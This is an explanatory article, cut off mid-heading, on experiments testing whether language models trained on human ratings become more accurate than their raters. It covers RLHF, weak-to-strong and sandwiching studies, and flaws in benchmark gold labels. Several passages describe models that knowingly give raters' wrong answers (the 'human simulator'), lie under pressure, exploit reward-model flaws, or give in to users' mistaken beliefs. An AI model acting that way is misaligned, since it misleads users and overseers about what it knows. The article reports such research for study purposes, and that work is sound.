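# Can a Model Be More Accurate Than the People Who Rate It? How Experiments Measure This and What They Find

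## What it means for a model to be more accurate than its raters

Developers first train a language model to predict the text in a very large body of writing. This stage, called pretraining, gives the model a great deal of factual knowledge, but the model does not yet consistently respond to questions by answering them. Developers train it to do so in later stages, and one widely used method has people compare the model's answers and mark the ones they prefer. A rater is a person whose judgments are used as training labels in this way, or a model used in place of such a person.

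Raters get some factual questions wrong. A model that learns from them might learn their mistakes too, or it might end up more accurate than they are. To tell which, an experimenter needs a gold label for each question, which is the answer counted as correct in scoring. Gold labels come from experts, a verified source or a mechanical check. Developers can also train a model directly on a mechanical check, where one exists. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes this training on "verifiable rewards" as the newest branch of the field and a complement to training on human preferences. Raters' errors therefore matter most on questions that no program can check.

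### From comparisons to a trained model

The standard training method comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes how OpenAI trained its InstructGPT models with about 40 contractors as raters. As an example, suppose a model trained this way is asked, "What happens if you break a mirror?" *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) mentions the belief that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck as a common misconception that GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, would repeat.

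InstructGPT's raters first wrote example answers for the model to imitate. This produced a first version of the policy, the model that answers questions. The policy then wrote several answers to each prompt, and the raters ranked four to nine of them at a time. Each ranking breaks down into pairs, and each pair records which of two answers the rater preferred. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairs.

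A second model, the reward model, learns from these pairs. It takes a question and an answer and returns a number, the score. Training adjusts it until the gap between two scores predicts the raters' choice:

probability that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If 70% of raters prefer "You will have seven years of bad luck" to "Nothing, apart from the broken glass", a reward model fitted only to this pair would score the superstition about 0.85 higher than the true answer, because a gap of that size corresponds to a 70% preference.

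The raters aren't involved in the last stage. The policy answers new questions, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the policy close to its starting version. If the policy could choose only between our two answers and started by giving the true one 60% of the time, the best trade-off between score and penalty would lower that to about 39% with a penalty weight of 1, and to about 2% with a weight of 0.2. Training would make a mostly correct policy mostly wrong, even though every part of the process worked as designed.

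Real training, however, covers many questions besides the one about the mirror. InstructGPT's reward model used one set of parameters to fit comparisons from about 33,000 prompts, so its scores for the mirror answers depend partly on whatever general rule it learned from the others. If that rule is close to "prefer the true answer", the model may score the mirror answers correctly despite its raters' errors, but if it is closer to "prefer what these people like", the model will score the superstition higher.

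The labels also reflect more than judgments of fact. Ouyang and colleagues told their raters to consider truthfulness, but prioritized helpfulness to the user during training. A rater who knows that mirrors are harmless may still prefer a false answer that is better written.

### Three different claims

The claim that a model "beat its raters" could mean that the policy answers questions more accurately than the raters do. Experimenters test this by giving both the same questions and scoring their answers against gold labels. A higher score for the policy doesn't show that the raters' labels improved it, because a large model may have been more accurate than its raters before it was trained on their labels. In that case the labels may have had no effect or even made the model less accurate, and experimenters can only find out by measuring its accuracy before training.

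It could also mean that the reward model picks the correct answer out of a pair more often than the raters do. The accuracy figures usually reported for reward models don't show this, because they measure agreement with people. Ouyang and colleagues found that their reward models predicted the preferences of the raters they were trained on 72.4% of the time and those of a held-out group 69.6% of the time, while the raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. By this measure, a reward model that favoured the superstition on the mirror question would count as right if the raters favoured it too.

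A good reward model does not guarantee a good policy, either. Lambert stresses that the reward is at best a proxy for what developers want. A policy trained against it for long enough tends to exploit its flaws. For example, a reward model could rank nearly every ordinary pair correctly but overrate one style of confident, polished falsehood, and the policy would then learn to produce that style. Conversely, a strong penalty may keep a knowledgeable policy accurate even if its reward model is poor.

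A third reading is that raters with a model's help may do better than the same raters alone. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, gave people hard multiple-choice questions and an unreliable chat assistant to consult. The assisted participants beat the assistant's score by about 10 percentage points and their own unaided scores by up to 36. Assistance of this kind can produce better labels, but nobody trained a model on the participants' answers, so the study did not test whether such a model would be more accurate than the assisted raters.

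### Why a model could exceed its raters

A model can be more accurate than its raters partly because training averages out independent errors, which are mistakes that one rater makes and most others do not. If one contractor misreads the mirror question and marks the wrong answer while the other nine mark the right one, a model that fits all ten learns mainly from the nine. *Transcendence* (2024) formalizes this idea. A generative model that imitates many experts implicitly takes a majority vote among them, and it can outperform every one of them if their errors are diverse and the model gives its most probable answer instead of sampling at random.

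Averaging raters' answers does not correct a misconception that most of them share. If seven in ten raters believe that a broken mirror brings bad luck, hiring a thousand more from the same population only gives a more precise estimate of that 70%. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) notes that "nonexperts often share their misconceptions about a topic" and concludes that a majority vote is not always reliable. Superstition is only one source of such errors. As models take on harder subjects, Evans and colleagues expect human judges to end up, in the limit, like a hunter-gatherer asked whether birds evolved from dinosaurs.

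To get past a shared misconception, the model needs information that the raters lack, and the obvious source is pretraining. The web contains a lot of folklore about mirrors, but also a lot of text explaining that it is folklore. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) argues that a supervisor therefore does not have to teach a strong model new capabilities. The labels only have to elicit capabilities it already has, in effect by indicating which task is wanted, and they can do that even if a fair number of them are wrong.

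*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) reports a case in which a model was more accurate than human annotators. The task was to tell which of two blog posts a man had written. The annotators were right 60% of the time, while a pretrained model reached 80%, whether it learned from gold labels or only from labels it generated itself. The annotators' labels did not bring out the same ability. Only 53.8% of the ones used as training examples were correct, barely better than chance, so labels with enough errors seem to stop indicating the task at all.

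Researchers disagree about how generally this "elicitation" view holds. Lambert supports it with the example of OLMoE, an open model whose average benchmark score rose from 35 to 48 when its developers revised only the later stages of training. But he thinks the view fits light training better than the compute-heavy reinforcement learning used for frontier models, because that kind of training can do more than bring out abilities the model already had.

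### Why it could learn to predict the raters instead

Pretraining also supplies knowledge of what people believe, and the labels may elicit that knowledge. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this problem with an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond. The system predicts what a security camera will show, and a second component, the reporter, answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People can train the reporter only on scenes they understand. Training could produce a "direct translator", which translates the system's own model of events into human terms, or a "human simulator", which answers with what a person watching the video would conclude. If a thief tampers with the camera well enough, the direct translator reports the theft, while the human simulator reports that the diamond is still there.

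On scenes that people judge correctly, the two reporters give identical answers, so the training data cannot distinguish between them. Where people err, training favours the human simulator because its answers match their labels. For example, if the raters' majority is right on 950 of 1,000 factual questions and its answers serve as the labels, a model that always gives the true answer contradicts 50 labels, while a model that predicts the majority contradicts none.

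The same example shows why average accuracy is weak evidence. A model that perfectly simulates the majority gets all 50 questions about misconceptions wrong but still scores 95%. If the typical individual rater gets 85% of these questions right, the model scores higher than nearly everyone who trained it.

Simplicity could lead a model to learn the truth rather than its raters' errors. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that neural networks tend to fit simple functions first. For a model with a well-developed notion of truth, "give the true answer" might be a simpler rule than "give the true answer, except on these 50 topics", and the raters' scattered slips would then look like noise. The paper adds that systematic errors are different, because if raters regularly reward agreement with the user, then "agree with the user" is also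 a simple rule and fits many of the labels.

Much therefore depends on which concept is more salient to the model, meaning which one training picks up more readily. Burns and colleagues warn that future models will probably represent human behaviour very well, whereas the strong models in their own experiments may have had no existing representation of a small model's mistakes. Those models may therefore have avoided copying their supervisor more easily than future models will avoid copying human raters. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) lists human beliefs among the features that could be more salient than truth. Its experiments used other features, such as the political leaning of a statement, and most of the methods tested found the salient feature even when the prompt asked about factual correctness.

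### Truthfulness and honesty

A human simulator gives false answers even though the model has the information to give true ones, so its fault is different from ignorance. Evans and colleagues call a system truthful if what it says is true, and honest if it says only what it believes. A model that believes the superstition about broken mirrors and repeats it is honest but not truthful. A model is neither honest nor truthful if it represents breaking a mirror as harmless but answers "seven years of bad luck" because raters reward that answer.

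Belief is an awkward word to apply to a model. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines it operationally, as the answer a model gives consistently to neutral questions, and counts it as a lie when the model contradicts that answer under pressure. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60).

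Most experiments on raters and models measure truthfulness rather than honesty because, as Ouyang and colleagues noted, an experimenter can check a statement against the world but cannot directly observe what a model believes. Honesty still matters for interpreting the results. When a model gives the raters' wrong answer, better labels may help if the model has already learned the right one, but are much less likely to help if it hasn't.

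### The main kinds of experiment

In a sandwiching experiment, non-experts work with a model that is more capable at the task than they are but less capable than the experts who check the result. Weak-to-strong experiments replace the human raters with a less capable model, the weak supervisor, whose labels are used to train a more capable one, the strong student. In other experiments, a reward model and its raters judge the same pairs of answers, and researchers score both against gold labels. Some researchers also train models without any human labels, or only with labels for questions easy enough that people rarely get them wrong. This keeps raters' mistakes out of the training labels but doesn't remove human misconceptions the model learned during pretraining.

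## Choosing the questions, the gold answers and the score

All of these experiments need questions that raters often get wrong and experts can settle. If raters already answer 95% of the questions correctly, even a perfect model can beat them by only 5 percentage points, and errors in the gold answers could explain a gap that small. If experts can't settle a question, it has no gold answer to score against.

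### Where non-experts go wrong

Most researchers take their questions from benchmarks, which are published sets of questions with answers. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), one of the most widely used, has 15,908 four-option questions on 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional medicine. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) reports that workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, got 34.5% of the questions right, where guessing would give 25%. The paper's estimate for experts, about 89.8%, combines the scores of top candidates in the original exams with an educated guess where no such scores were available.

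GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A) is a harder set of biology, physics and chemistry questions, which specialists wrote to resist a web search. LabIndex, a website that catalogues benchmarks, lists accuracy as 34% for skilled non-experts with unrestricted web access and 65% for experts in the field, or 74% after discounting the experts' clear mistakes. Experts scored 81.3% on the 198 questions of the Diamond subset, but its compilers chose those questions partly because expert checkers had answered them correctly.

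The best models are now well above that level. In September 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* leaderboard with 95.45%, and Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models. A sandwiching experiment requires a model that falls between non-experts and experts, so GPQA still suits experiments with weaker models but not with the strongest ones.

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote the 817 questions in *TruthfulQA* expecting that some people would answer them falsely. The questions cover health, law, superstitions and other topics, including what happens if you smash a mirror. The researchers tested a first batch on GPT-3, dropped the ones it consistently got right, and used that experience to write 380 more. *TruthfulQA* is the only one of the three benchmarks designed to collect misconceptions. However, the researchers selected the questions for their effect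 on a model and did not measure how many people hold each false belief, so a question that misleads "some humans" may not mislead most raters.

Low accuracy alone doesn't show that raters share a misconception either. Someone who knows the answer to 12% of four-option questions and guesses evenly on the rest will score 34%, the same as GPQA's non-experts. If every rater were like that, about 34% would choose the correct option on a typical question and 22% would choose each wrong one, so the most common answer in a large enough group would be right on nearly every question. Real guesses are less even, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Still, many errors on MMLU and GPQA probably come from ignorance and tend to be spread across the wrong options, whereas the errors on the mirror question are all the same wrong answer.

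### Errors in the gold labels

Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, had 14 experts re-examine 100 MMLU questions from each subject. They estimate that 6.49% of the benchmark's questions contain errors. Some questions are unclear or lack necessary context. Others have no correct option, more than one correct option, or a wrong gold label. In one formal logic question, a formula is marked correct and the same formula without its redundant brackets is marked incorrect. The law questions are based on US law but don't specify it, so a rater could give the right answer for another country and still lose the point.

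The errors are spread very unevenly across subjects. The experts found faults in 57% of the virology questions, and about a third had a wrong gold label. When Gema and colleagues removed the faulty virology questions, one version of Meta's Llama 3.1 rose from 16th place to joint first.

Even a few wrong gold labels can affect a large share of the rater-wrong questions, which are the questions on which the raters' majority answer differs from the gold label. Suppose a test has 1,000 two-option questions, 50 of them with the wrong gold label, and the raters' majority gives the true answer 90% of the time. The majority will differ from the gold label on 95 questions because the raters are wrong, and on another 45 because the gold label is wrong. The raters are therefore right on nearly a third of the rater-wrong questions, and a model is scored as correcting them on those only if it gives a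 false answer.

Models sometimes match faulty gold labels. Gema and colleagues found that in law and formal logic, some models scored at least as well on the faulty questions as on the sound ones, and they suggest that the models had memorized the answers. GPQA Diamond may have a similar problem. LabIndex reports an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that about 8% of GPQA Diamond's questions may be invalid, yet the top models score over 95%. Either the true share of invalid questions is lower, or the models are giving the expected answer to some of them. They could do this without having seen the answers, since a question writer's mistake can be predictable.

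For TruthfulQA, Lin and colleagues asked an outside researcher to choose between a true and a false reference answer for 100 questions. The researcher disagreed with their labels on 7% of the questions, though they suspect that some of these disagreements were the researcher's mistakes.

Experts should therefore re-check the gold labels before anyone draws conclusions from the questions the raters got wrong. *Fantastic Bugs* (2025) describes a statistical method for flagging suspicious questions, which can reduce the work. When experts reviewed the questions it flagged, up to 84% had problems. The review should include questions the model got right as well as those it got wrong, because corrections to the latter can only raise its score.

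### Clues in the answer options

Multiple-choice answers are easy to score, but the options may give the answer away. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% on the original multiple-choice TruthfulQA without seeing the questions. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* explains that many of the reference answers were paraphrases of one another, so a test-taker could often do well by picking the odd one out. It introduces a new version with one true and one false answer to each question.

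The new two-option version of TruthfulQA also contains clues to the correct answer. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to pick the correct option without seeing the question. The model reached 83% on this version and 39% on MMLU. They note that GPQA's designers took explicit measures against such shortcuts.

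Whether answering from the options alone counts as a flaw depends on how the model does it. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) had three leading models answer without seeing the question and then guess what it was. The models succeeded on 83% of TruthfulQA items, but only 6% remained after the researchers set aside those where the guessed question matched the real one. Anyone who reads the option "you will have seven years of bad luck" can infer that the question is about something like a broken mirror, and a model that knows the superstition is false can then legitimately choose the other answer.

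In *Judging by the Cover*, though, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) report a result that knowledge can't explain. Their classifier correctly identified 68.9% of TruthfulQA's answers as true or false using only six features of an answer's wording, such as its length, how much it hedged and how many negations it contained. According to the paper's project page, 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. This difference is partly to be expected, since the true response to a misconception is often "no".

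The problem is more serious for experiments on raters than for ordinary testing, because the model usually trains on labelled questions from the same benchmark. If raters were right on 60% of TruthfulQA's pairs, their labels would still slightly favour answers with negations, and a student that learned only this preference might score close to 69%. It would seem more accurate than its raters without having learned any of the facts being tested.

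Namjoo and colleagues found direct evidence that models learn such rules. They trained classifiers on TruthfulQA and tested them on 131 misconception questions in which the false answer had the wording typical of true ones. A classifier built on Llama-3.2-3B, a small Meta model, got 26.7% right, far worse than guessing. After training on a cleaned set of 476 TruthfulQA pairs, it got 45.0%, so cleaning helped but did not solve the problem. A test with the clues reversed like this would be a useful addition to any experiment that trains on TruthfulQA.

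Another remedy is to hide the options. Chandak and colleagues have the model write its own answer and ask a second model whether it matches the gold answer. They tested this on difficult mathematics problems, where a program could check the results. Even when the second model was small, its agreement with the program was 0.97, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Multiple-choice scores reached only 0.26, and a much larger model that judged answers without seeing the gold answer reached 0.72. On questions about misconceptions, the second model needs the gold answer because it may share the raters' false beliefs.

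### Answers in the pretraining data

A model may also have seen the gold answers during pretraining. Balepur and colleagues sampled up to 1,000 questions from each of 12 benchmarks and searched the web for them. They estimate that 45% of MMLU questions and 47% of TruthfulQA questions appear online with their answers. The true shares are probably higher, since people searching by hand found copies that the automated search missed. They did not check GPQA.

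Ten models averaged 85% accuracy on the MMLU questions found online and 75% on the rest. Memorization could explain the gap, but so could difficulty, if the exam questions that people copy into study aids tend to be easier. On TruthfulQA, the models scored slightly lower on the questions found online (76%) than on the rest (78%).

Removing copied questions still leaves what Burns and colleagues call pretraining leakage. Pretraining text contains much correct human writing on the subjects of these benchmarks, so in a sense better-informed people have already supervised the model. When a student beats its raters on medical questions, it may be drawing on what doctors wrote. The student is still more accurate than its raters, but Burns and colleagues warn that knowledge no human has written down may be harder to elicit.

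The three benchmarks compare as follows.

| | MMLU | GPQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-expert accuracy | 34.5% to 57.2%, depending on the study | 34% with web access | 94% with web access (one person) |
| Doubtful questions or gold labels | about 6.5% | about 8% of Diamond, by one estimate | 7% disputed by one checker |
| Accuracy from the options alone | 39% (chance 25%) | designed to prevent it | 83% (chance 50%) |
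| Questions found online | 45% | not audited | 47% |

None of them provides a set of questions that most raters have been shown to get wrong for the same reason, so a researcher who needs one has to test questions on raters first.

### Measuring the raters

Published figures for human accuracy are a poor substitute for testing the raters in the experiment. On MMLU, the unassisted participants in the study by Bowman and colleagues averaged 57.2%, over 20 points more than the Mechanical Turk workers, even though they had no web access and the average excludes one participant who did far better. Participants in the MMLU study in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023) were told that average human accuracy was 50%. A model that scored 45% would be above the figure for the Mechanical Turk workers but below the other two.

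Time also makes a large difference to people's scores. Bowman and colleagues also used QuALITY, a reading test on stories of about 5,000 words, and gave participants five minutes per question, too little time to read the story. Participants scored 48.6%, while the best published result for people without a time limit is about 94%.

The human score on TruthfulQA shows how web access can make a baseline unsuitable. It comes from one person who answered 250 questions with internet access and a suggested two minutes for each. The score is a reasonable check on whether the gold labels are defensible, but it doesn't measure how accurate raters would be from memory, which is when their misconceptions are most likely to affect the labels they give.

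The raters who produce the training labels should therefore also answer the test questions, with the same time limit and web access, and none of those answers should go into training. The test format should also match their labeling work. If they label by choosing between two answers, they should do the same in the test, because recognizing a true answer is often easier than producing one.

The experimenter also has to decide whether to compare the model with individual raters or with their majority. Bowman and colleagues combined four participants' answers in a vote weighted by each person's confidence, which raised accuracy on MMLU from 57.2% to 66.0%. If a model trained on those participants' individual answers had reached 62%, it would have beaten the typical participant but not the group. Averaging out the participants' independent errors could be enough to explain such a result. The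 majority is the stricter comparison, and a model that beats it is more likely to have used something it learned from a source other than the raters. On the QuALITY questions, the vote raised accuracy by only 1.4 points, so the benefit of averaging has to be measured for each task.

Raters can give wrong answers because they are careless or because they don't know the right ones. To detect carelessness, researchers often hide questions with known answers among the ordinary ones. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, analyse a scheme that pays a bonus to raters who do well on the hidden questions. They conclude that these questions should have highly certain answers and look like all the others. Researchers can use such questions to identify people who click at random, but not careful raters who believe that broken mirrors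 bring bad luck, because those raters get the clear-cut questions right. This is useful in a study of misconceptions, because researchers can exclude careless raters without also excluding the false beliefs under study. Excluding raters for wrong answers to the ordinary questions would remove those beliefs too.

### Two ratios and what they leave out

Weak-to-strong experiments usually report performance gap recovered (PGR), which Burns and colleagues define as:

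PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

Each term is an accuracy on the same test questions. The strong ceiling is the strong model's accuracy after training on gold labels. A PGR of 0 means the student is no more accurate than its weak supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it reaches the strong ceiling.

The formula leaves out the strong model's accuracy before training. Suppose the weak supervisor scores 60%, the strong ceiling is 80%, and the strong model's score falls from 75% to 72% after training on the weak supervisor's labels. PGR is then (72 − 60) / (80 − 60), or 60%, which looks like a success even though the labels made the model worse.

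Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, measure progress from the untrained baseline instead:

recovery = (student − untrained baseline) / (strong ceiling − untrained baseline)

In the same example, recovery is (72 − 75) / (80 − 75), or −60%, which shows that training made the model less accurate. But recovery leaves out the weak supervisor's accuracy, so it can be high when the student has learned a lot but is still less accurate than the supervisor. If the supervisor scores 80%, the untrained model 50%, the student 74% and the strong ceiling is 82%, recovery is 75%.

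Recovery also depends on how researchers test the untrained model. A pretrained model may be able to solve a problem but fail to give the answer in the required form. In the chess experiments by Uzunoğlu and colleagues, every untrained model scored 0.0%, so recovery is the student's accuracy divided by the strong ceiling. Some of the student's gain may come from learning how to respond rather than from learning chess. Putting a few worked examples in the untrained model's prompt gives a fairer baseline, as long as the examples don't come from the test.

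Both ratios are unstable when the denominator is small. If gold labels would raise accuracy by only 2 points, a chance fluctuation of 1 point in the student's score changes recovery by 50 percentage points. Papers that report all four accuracies (supervisor, untrained baseline, student and strong ceiling) let readers calculate either ratio and check how large its denominator is.

### Counting who is right on which question

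Even four accuracies don't show whether the model and the raters fail on the same questions. For that, the experimenter has to compare them question by question. Here is an invented result for 100 questions:

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Raters right** | 52 | 8 |
| **Raters wrong** | 18 | 22 |

The raters score 60% and the model 70%. The model's net gain is the share of questions only the model gets right minus the share only the raters get right, which here is 18% − 8%, or 10 points. In the table, the model corrects 18 of the raters' 40 errors and introduces 8 new ones. A model that corrected 10 errors and introduced none would have the same net gain but would be much safer to use in place of the raters.

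A researcher can fill in such a table only if the model and the raters answered the same questions. Bowman and colleagues, for example, used one sample of 100 questions for people working alone and another for people working with the assistant, so their results provide an average for each group but can't be used to fill in the table.

Net gain can still conceal the difference that matters most here. Consider a test with 850 ordinary questions and 150 questions about common misconceptions, and two models trained on the same raters' labels:

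| Correct answers | Raters | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 850 ordinary questions | 680 (80%) | 765 (90%) | 697 (82%) |
| 150 misconception questions | 15 (10%) | 15 (10%) | 90 (60%) |
| All 1,000 questions | 695 (69.5%) | 780 (78.0%) | 787 (78.7%) |

The two models have almost the same average, and their net gains are 8.5 and 9.2 points. With a strong ceiling of 90%, their PGRs would be 41% and 45%. But model A is no better than its raters on the misconceptions and gains only on the ordinary questions, as one would expect if it had mainly averaged out independent errors. Model B is only slightly better than the raters on the ordinary questions but gets most of the misconceptions right.

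The ranking also depends on the mix of questions. If the 1,000 questions included 50 misconception questions instead of 150, the same models would score 86.0% (model A) and 80.9% (model B).

The overall score on the questions that the raters got wrong isn't enough to tell the two models apart. If the raters' figures in the table are for their majority answers, there are 305 such questions, 170 ordinary and 135 about misconceptions. Assuming that neither model loses any question that the raters got right, model A corrects 85 of the 305 (28%) and model B corrects 92 (30%). The difference appears only when the two kinds of question are scored separately. A corrects half of the ordinary errors and none of the misconceptions, while B corrects 10% of the ordinary errors and 56% of the misconceptions.

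For questions where the raters' majority answer is wrong, the untrained baseline's accuracy is a better standard of comparison than the raters' own. The majority gets none of these questions right by definition, so any model will seem to improve on it. With two options per question, even random guessing will be right about half the time. The comparison should also count the errors that the model introduces on other questions.

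### How many questions are enough

A 10-point gain on 100 questions could easily be luck. In the earlier two-by-two table, the model and the raters were both right or both wrong on 74 questions, so only the other 26 help to show which is more accurate. If the model and the raters were equally accurate, each of those 26 would be equally likely to favour either one, and a split at least as uneven as the observed 18 to 8, in either direction, would occur about 8% of the time. This exact two-sided paired test therefore gives a p-value of about 0.08, which misses the usual threshold of 0.05. The standard error of the gain is 5 points, so the true gain could plausibly be anything from about zero to 20 points.

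With 200 questions and the same proportions, the split would be 36 to 16 and the p-value would fall below 0.01. But adding questions doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from having few raters. If only four people supplied the rater baseline, as in the study by Bowman and colleagues, another four might have done noticeably better or worse on the same questions.

A statistically insignificant difference isn't evidence that two accuracies are equal. Uzunoğlu and colleagues use an exact paired test to compare student models trained on selected weak labels with those trained on gold labels, and they call recovery "near-lossless" when the test finds no significant difference. That result is informative on a large test set, but on a small one a student could be several points less accurate and still be called near-lossless.

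This limit affects misconception questions first, because there are usually few of them. A random sample of 100 questions from the 1,000-question test would include about 15. If a model got 30% of those right and the raters got 10%, the difference would be three questions. Even if those three were the only disagreements and all favoured the model, the p-value would be 0.25. When every disagreement favours the model, it takes at least six to get below 0.05. With a true difference of 20 points, that requires about 30 misconception questions if the model makes no new errors, and considerably more if it does. Researchers can include extra misconception questions and report the two groups separately, so that they don't have to test thousands of ordinary questions to reach that number.

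## Sandwiching studies: non-experts working with a stronger model

The researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed sandwiching experiments in 2021 as practice for supervising models that may one day know more than any expert. Nobody could check whether supervision of such models had worked, so the experiments use tasks where experts still outperform the model and can check the results.

In the design Bowman and colleagues describe, non-experts try to get a model to perform the task reliably. They may question the model, train it or use it in any other way, but they may not use help from experts, including anything experts have already written. Experts take part only at the end, when they judge how well the non-experts did.

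In their example, people with no medical training would have to get sound medical advice from a language model without asking a doctor or opening a textbook. The model has absorbed more medical research than any one doctor, along with a lot of outdated and mistaken material. The non-experts might accept only the answers that the model gives consistently and for consistent reasons. If doctors then find mistakes, the non-experts try another method. The aim is to find one that works the first time, because people will need it on questions where no expert can correct them.

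### The first experiment

Bowman and colleagues ran the first test in 2022. They hired ten people through the data-labelling company Surge AI, five for MMLU and five for the timed QuALITY reading test. Each person answered 100 questions with a chat assistant and then a different 100 alone. The assistant was a 52-billion-parameter model. On MMLU it received only what participants chose to type, and they could reset the conversation whenever they suspected its replies were justifying an earlier mistake.

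The researchers excluded one participant from each group of five. Working alone, one of them scored 84% on MMLU and the other 89% on QuALITY, better than the model's best results, so they were not non-experts in the sense the design requires. Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that excluding them made it harder to observe cases where the assistant fails to help.

| Accuracy | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
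| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best method tried | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the model, weighted vote of four | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The human-model pair's lead over the model alone depends on how hard the researchers tried to get good answers from the model. On MMLU, the lead is 18 points when the model simply picks an option, but only 10 points when it writes out its reasoning 20 times and answers from the version that a preference model rates highest.

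Access to the assistant also made people more confident. On QuALITY, their average confidence rose from 38% to 75%, close to their accuracy of 76.8%. On MMLU, it rose from 54% to 80%, somewhat above their accuracy of 75.4%. When the researchers combined the four participants' answers, 84 MMLU answers reached the maximum confidence of 99%, but only 81% of those were correct. Keeping just the most confident labels would therefore still have left about 16 wrong ones.

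According to their notes, participants learned to trust the assistant on single facts and to distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. Many asked for definitions before asking about the question itself, or asked about each option as a separate true-or-false question, resetting the conversation in between. They also found that the assistant readily accepted corrections, which helped when they were right, but it sometimes accepted their misunderstandings too. For example, it might give a number if asked how many years of bad luck a broken mirror brings.

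### What the experiment left out

The experiment departed from Cotra's proposal in two ways, which Bowman and colleagues call relaxations. Both made the study much cheaper. First, the benchmarks' existing gold labels took the place of the experts, which limits the study to questions that somebody has already settled. Second, participants could talk to the model but not retrain it, so the experiment measured the quality of the labels that a person and a model can produce together. Those labels were about 75% accurate, and a policy trained on them might either correct the remaining errors or learn them.

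There is some reason to expect the second outcome. Voting can remove the independent errors of people who work alone, but people who consult the same assistant may all pick up the same mistake from it. On MMLU, voting removed about a fifth of unassisted participants' errors but only about a tenth of assisted participants' errors. Four participants are too few to settle the matter, and on QuALITY voting helped the assisted participants far more than the unassisted ones. But the model already tends to make the mistakes that people pick up from it, and training the model on the resulting labels would reinforce those mistakes.

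The researchers also showed participants the correct answer after each question so that they could discover which strategies worked. This feedback wouldn't be available for a problem that experts haven't solved. It probably had little effect on the scores, since accuracy in the assisted condition rose by an average of only 0.7% between the first half of the questions and the second.

### Supervising the model or deferring to it

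A person can gain a lot from an assistant without being able to tell when it is wrong. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed Bowman's data and found that on MMLU, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages on questions they got right and 5.6 on those they got wrong. In a second dataset from the same researchers, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. Recchia and colleagues suspect that participants often answered the question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise accepted what the model told them.

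The conversations don't prove this, because a hard question could cause both a long conversation and a wrong answer. But the rule would be enough to produce scores like those on MMLU. Suppose a participant knows the answers to 40% of the questions and guesses among four options on the rest, which gives a score of 55% when working alone. Suppose the model scores 60%, both on the questions the person knows and on the others. If the person answers the familiar questions and copies the model on the rest, the pair scores 40% + (60% × 60%) = 76%, without the person ever catching the model in a mistake. The real pairs scored 75.4%.

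The benefit of the rule shrinks as models improve. The pair's lead over the model equals the share of questions the person knows multiplied by the model's error rate. In the example, the lead is 40% × 40%, or 16 points. If the model were right 95% of the time, the lead would be 2 points.

The rule would also leave misconceptions uncorrected, because it works only if people know what they don't know. A participant who is certain that a broken mirror brings bad luck has no reason to consult the assistant, so the label will be wrong even if the assistant would have given the right answer.

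Recchia and colleagues then ran their own experiment on questions that most people cannot answer from memory. They recruited 192 people online and gave each person four two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. When the researchers had asked the model (GPT-3.5) directly, it had answered exactly three of each participant's four questions correctly. Participants knew only that it was right most of the time. They gave an answer, talked to the model for as long as they liked, and answered again.

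Working with the model raised participants' accuracy from 55% to 71%. But the model alone scored 75%, so participants would have done better to copy its answer every time.

There are two ways to do worse than the model's own answers. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting a model's incorrect answers and under-reliance as rejecting its correct ones. Because each participant saw exactly one question that the model got wrong, approximate rates for both follow from the published figures:

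| Model's own answer | Questions | Participant right after the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 576 | about 473 (82%) |
| Wrong | 192 | 72 (38%) |
| All | 768 | about 545 (71%) |

Participants were wrong on about 103 questions that the model got right, and right on 72 that it got wrong. This difference accounts for their scoring 4 points lower than the model.

Even the 72 successes overstate participants' ability to catch errors. In 20 of those conversations, the model gave the correct answer after all, perhaps because the participant had worded the question differently. In 40, participants got the model to contradict itself or pieced the answer together from several questions. Recchia and colleagues point out that looking for contradictions would fail against a model that is competently deceptive or consistently mistaken. A model that learned a misconception from thousands of web pages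 could well repeat it consistently.

### More time, web access and better-paid participants

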